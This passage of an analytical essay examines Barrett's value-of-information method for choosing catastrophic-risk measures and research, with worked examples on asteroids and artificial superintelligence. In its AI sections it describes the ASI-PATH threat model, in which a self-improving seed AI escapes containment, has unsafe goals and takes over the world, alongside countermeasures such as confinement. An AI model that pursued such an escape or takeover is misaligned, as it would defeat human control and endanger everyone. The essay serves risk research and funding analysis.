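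Spending has also differed from the assumed $250 million a year. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives planetary defense funding as $135.5 million in fiscal year 2023. It puts the cost of NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch by June 2028, at $1.6 billion. NASA (2026) reported in October that development was continuing.

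NEO Surveyor will search for dark asteroids and comets, which glow in infrared as the Sun warms them. Barrett assumes that tracking does not reduce the risk from dark comets without further investment. If the telescope's full cost is added to the $7.5 billion and Barrett's other inputs stay the same, tracking would need to remove only about 8% of the dark-comet risk to beat the stockpile, even with nuclear war included. A comet discovered on its final approach may leave too little time for a deflection mission. Still, the assumption of no reduction looks like a weak basis for choosing between spending $7.5 billion and $1.8 trillion.

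## Using the method to choose research, including research on AI

Barrett wanted to expand the asteroid example into a model of every important global catastrophic risk and the main ways of reducing each. With it, a funder could compare a survey for dark comets with a study of how AI systems fail. Building the model in detail from the start would take far too long, so Barrett proposed working breadth-first. The analyst lists the risks and measures, gives each input only a rough lower and upper bound, and calculates which uncertainties matter most to the choice of measures. Researchers then study those uncertainties, the analyst updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

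The plan is weakest in its first pass, because the value-of-information results that guide all the later steps come from guessed bounds. In the asteroid example, updating one input raised the formula's answer more than tenfold. A shallow model can also only measure how much research helps in choosing among measures already on the list, so it leaves out the chance that a study might produce a better measure.

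Still, listing risks and actions side by side can show where precision isn't needed. Baum and Barrett point out that when one action reduces two risks, the relative size of those risks matters less. For example, a funder considering a food reserve doesn't need to know exactly how the risk divides between nuclear winter and the winter after an asteroid or comet impact. Baum and Barrett think the largest uncertainty in the field is what happens after a catastrophe, which researchers have studied less than the causes.

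### Budgets and the knapsack problem

Choosing measures on a fixed budget is what operations researchers call a knapsack problem, in which someone must choose which items, each with its own size and value, to put in a bag that can't hold them all. Barrett's rule of buying measures one at a time, the most cost-effective first, is a quick way to make the choice.

This rule is easy to follow but can miss the best combination. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Measure A costs $6 million and removes 9 units of risk (one unit is again a one-in-a-million reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe). Measures B and C cost $5 million each and remove 7 units each. A removes the most risk per dollar, so the funder buys it and has $4 million left, too little for B or C. Buying B and C instead would have removed 14 units.

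If the reductions add up, the rule never falls short of the best possible total by more than the reduction from the first measure that doesn't fit the budget. It therefore works well when each measure takes a small share of the budget. Barrett defends it by arguing that a perfect solution, which would account for every interaction between risks and measures, could be intractable. But interactions affect his rule too. If arms control and a food reserve would each halve the risk from nuclear war, whichever the funder buys second removes only half as much risk as it would have alone. The funder should therefore recalculate the ranking after every purchase, which Barrett's series of decisions allows.

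Research has to come out of the same budget. If the funder spends $1 million on a study, it can no longer afford both B and C, and the best remaining purchase is A. That means 5 fewer units of risk reduction, so the study is worthwhile only if its results gain more than that. Barrett's formula leaves out budget limits, so it doesn't include this loss.

### Who would act on the results

The formula also assumes that one funder controls all the money or that several funders coordinate. Barrett acknowledges that this isn't true in practice. NASA works on asteroids, foundations have their own programs, and a company like Walmart affects how well society could cope with a disaster through its ordinary product decisions. Each has a limited budget and other aims.

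He replies that a credible assessment could still influence them if it showed that some measures were clearly better than others. Governments could move money between programs or write rules that reward risk reduction, companies might act for their reputation, and researchers respond to funding reviews and professional norms. This argument is plausible when the differences are large and clear. It gives less support for putting a dollar value on research, because an agency that can't buy food anyway gains nothing from learning that asteroid tracking is the better choice.

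Baum and Barrett suggest asking decision makers early what they are able and willing to do. The analyst can then drop impossible options and count the effort of persuading a reluctant agency as part of a measure's cost. Their example of research reaching a national leader is Mikhail Gorbachev, who said that work on nuclear winter had influenced him to act on nuclear weapons.

Baum is more cautious in GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. He writes that formal analysis of which analysis to do is possible but "adds an extra layer of complexity to the overall project", and that in the end people must use their judgment. The underlying analysis already takes a lot of work, and GCRI's analysis of the probability of nuclear war alone draws on 60 historical incidents. Baum advises starting with a small analysis to see whether a larger one would be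 productive. He thinks that people in the field, himself included, have often spent too much time on analysis and too little with decision makers.

His advice to work in stages fits Barrett's breadth-first plan, but GCRI's policy on numbers fits less well. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, from GCRI, describes a middle position between quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything very uncertain. The institute gives numbers only where it has a sufficiently rigorous basis for them. Barrett's first pass needs at least a range for every risk on the list, including those with the weakest basis for one, and AI is probably the hardest case.

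### What Barrett and Baum recommend for AI

Barrett's 2017 paper names AI as a possible source of global catastrophe but includes no calculation for it. In their chapter on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more intelligent than humans across a broad range of domains, Barrett and Baum recommend using EVPI to assess research on ASI risk. They add that the cost-effectiveness version can help because it avoids putting a value on human extinction or on the benefits that a safe ASI might bring.

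AI research can enter such a calculation as a measure to reduce risk or as information. A project that builds a safety mechanism is a measure, with a cost and an effect on the risk. The chapter treats safety research this way when comparing it with relinquishment, a worldwide decision not to develop ASI. Relinquishment might greatly reduce the risk, but enforcing it would be expensive and society would give up the technology's benefits, so safety research could be more cost-effective. A project that estimates how likely a mechanism is to work provides information, and only this kind of project has an EVPI. Many projects do both, and a funder who counted only the information would undervalue them.

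### A fault tree without numbers

The same two authors also built a model that could supply the structure for a calculation. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, call it ASI-PATH. It covers one type of scenario: people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it becomes an ASI, gains enough of an advantage to take over the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions sit under AND gates, so all of them must hold:

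- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the ASI gains its advantage.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the total probability would be 53%. At 50% each, it would be 1.6%. Halving the probability of any one condition halves the total, so a funder could intervene at several points in the tree. Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to it, including review boards for risky projects, encouragement of safety research, and confinement of the AI.

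Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because many of the inputs are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They also don't know which type of logic gate belongs in one part of the tree. Developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before launch, or take measures while it is improving itself. If either kind is enough, safety fails only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both kinds are needed, safety fails when either one fails, which is an OR gate. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and use another "AND/OR?" gate for the measures built in before launch, which they divide into four types.

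The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. If each of the four types had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 0.8% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate a probability, and they name the choice of gate as a key uncertainty that research could reduce.

### Valuing one AI research question

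To turn that suggestion into a CEEVPI, Barrett's dollar value for perfect information, an analyst would need:

- the options open to the funder, including doing nothing
- the cost of each, including any benefits society gives up
- the probability of catastrophe with no new measure and with each option, on current knowledge
- the same probabilities under every answer the research might give, and the chance of each answer

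In an example with invented numbers, measures built in before launch have a 60% chance of failing, and measures taken during self-improvement have a 20% chance. For $100 million, a funder can either lower the first figure to 40% through work before launch or lower the second to 10% through better oversight afterwards. The two gates are equally likely. The table shows the chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe.

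| How the measures combine | No new spending | Work before launch | Better oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either kind is enough | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Both kinds are needed | 68% | 52% | 64% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 35% |

On average, work before launch removes 10 percentage points and oversight removes 5, so the funder picks the former. Research that settled the logic would make the funder switch to oversight if either kind were enough, and the average reduction would rise to 11 points. At the point of indifference, 11/(100 + w) = 10/100, so the research is worth at most $10 million. (Barrett's draw-by-draw version would give $25 million.)

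If neither option affects the other five conditions in the tree, those conditions multiply every figure in the table by the same amount and cancel out in the ratios. A funder already committed to buying one of these options could therefore value the research without knowing the overall probability of an ASI catastrophe. The funder would need that probability to decide whether to spend the $100 million on asteroids instead, or not to spend it at all.

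The $10 million limit also assumes that the study's answer would be certain to be correct. If a study were equally reliable whichever gate was correct, a report that either kind was enough could change the funder's choice only if the study were right more than about 86% of the time. Few people would promise that accuracy for a theoretical question about machines that don't exist yet.

### Measures and research that could raise the risk

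Several options for AI could do harm, whereas an asteroid survey is unlikely to make an impact more probable. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep control of AI, but Barrett and Baum note that enhanced humans might also build an unsafe ASI. Deciding whether to launch an ASI is even harder. Baum and Barrett describe it as a tradeoff between risks, because an unsafe ASI could cause a catastrophe while a safe one might prevent nuclear wars and pandemics. The right choice depends on how dangerous the world would be without the ASI, so an analyst can't treat AI as a separate branch of the tree.

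Barrett's formula can give badly wrong results for such options. Suppose measure A either removes 21 units of risk or adds 9, with equal probability, and B removes 5 for certain. Both cost $10 million. A removes 6 units on average, so the funder picks it. Perfect information would raise the average to 13 units, so the information is worth $11.7 million. The draw-by-draw formula gives minus $7.8 million, because it counts the discovery that A is harmful as a loss. Averaging before dividing fixes this case, but not the case of an option that earns money, as launching an ASI might. Such an option has a negative cost, so dividing by cost scores it below doing nothing if it reduces risk and above doing nothing if it increases risk.

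Barrett and Baum warn that "some aspects of ASI research could actually increase risks", and they advise researchers not to publish findings that are non-obvious, hard to get elsewhere, and useful to people who might cause harm, deliberately or not. EVPI is never negative for a lone decision maker, but it can be negative when other people can read the results.

The formula does not account for this harm. It measures each option against the risk after research, so if publication adds the same amount of risk with and without the measure, the added risk cancels out. The added risk can even raise the research's calculated value. Suppose a $10 million measure halves the risk from 20 units to 10. If publication raises the initial risk to 24 units, the measure reduces it to 12. The risk is now higher with or without the measure, but the formula values the research at $2 million because the measure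 removes 12 units instead of 10. An analyst could avoid this by measuring every option against the risk before research, though someone would still have to estimate how much harm publication might do.

### When the risk changes quickly

Barrett and Baum describe ASI risk as a race in which safety measures have to be in place before ASI arrives. A static formula doesn't include that deadline, even though research that takes five years can't inform a decision that someone will make in three.

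Suppose that over the next five years the annual risk is either 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, or the same figures in reverse. A measure that halves the risk from the start removes 15.5 units in total in either case. If the funder waits two years for research, the measure removes 1.5 fewer units when the risk is rising and 12 fewer when it is falling. A formula that uses the five-year average gives the same result for both cases. Barrett's suggestion of handling timing separately would work here only if the analyst gave "research first" its own, later starting date. For AI, how the risk will change over time is one of the main points in dispute.

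### Other ways of valuing AI risk research

Barrett and Baum's chapter cites an earlier attempt by Anna Salamon, in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to a skeptical account in The New Atlantis (2009), Salamon took a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion affected lives, worked out a dollar value, and concluded that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. The first two figures imply 490 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any study that might help. Foresight Institute's *Yet more thoughts on the Singularity Summit* agreed that AI deserved more effort but objected that the estimate left out the welfare of future AIs.

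The Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers asked 21 AI and existential-risk experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but it wasn't statistically significant.

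The sample is tiny, and the comparison is biased toward the new questions because the same eight people had already helped to screen the 75, and most of the questions that went forward had scored well. The platform questions were chosen mainly for popularity. Even so, the best platform question scored only 0.28% of the maximum possible, compared with 6.34% for the best new question, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective.

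These percentages use a different definition of the value of information from Barrett's. For an event c and the final outcome U, extinction, McCaslin and colleagues calculate

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the formula gives the expected change in belief. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise that estimate to 3% if it did. Without the sign, the estimate would drop to about 0.8%. The question of whether the sign will appear scores about 2.8% of the maximum, which would have put it among the study's best questions.

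Whether answering the question would improve a decision depends on the funder. A funder who would pay for a safety program at any risk above 0.5% will pay whether or not the sign appears, so the question has no value to them in Barrett's sense. A funder whose threshold is 0.9% would pay now but stop if the sign never appeared, so the question has some value to them. The score doesn't distinguish between these two funders because it includes neither measures nor costs.

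The conditional forecasts also mix evidence of risk with effects on risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, since a scare might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another project concerned participants expected deadlier warning shots to lower the risk. A warning shot can be evidence that the risk is high and also help reduce it. A funder choosing a measure needs to know what it would change, but McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their trees to causal links. They describe a later stage in which forecasters would estimate how much different policies reduce risk and what they cost, which is close to what Barrett's method requires. The interviews and question-writing already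 make the process labor-intensive, which is consistent with Baum's warning about extra layers of analysis.

A third approach compares AI safety directly with another cause. In *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) used Monte Carlo models to compare AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms, which people can produce without sunlight. They found with at least 84% confidence that resilient foods were more cost-effective.

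That figure alone isn't enough to decide which program to fund or how much research is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a food program always removes 10 units of risk, while an AI program at the same price removes 5 units in 84% of draws and 100 units in the other 16%. The food program removes more risk in 84% of draws, but the AI program removes twice as much on average, at 20.2 units. Perfect information would raise the average to 24.4. The decision depends on how much more risk the AI program removes in the draws where it does better, which can be calculated from the existing draws of a Monte Carlo model that compares both programs.

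In a companion paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues are 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million to prepare for a loss of industry is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They also conclude that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total. Both conclusions can be true because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem often do the most good. To account for this, an analyst would have to enter the first $40 million and later spending as separate measures, because Barrett's formula gives each measure one cost and one effect.

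The ranking of work on AI risk can also depend on how much is already spent on it. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. A ranking based on the effect of an additional dollar in 2020 may be wrong for a funder who gives after much larger sums have been spent.
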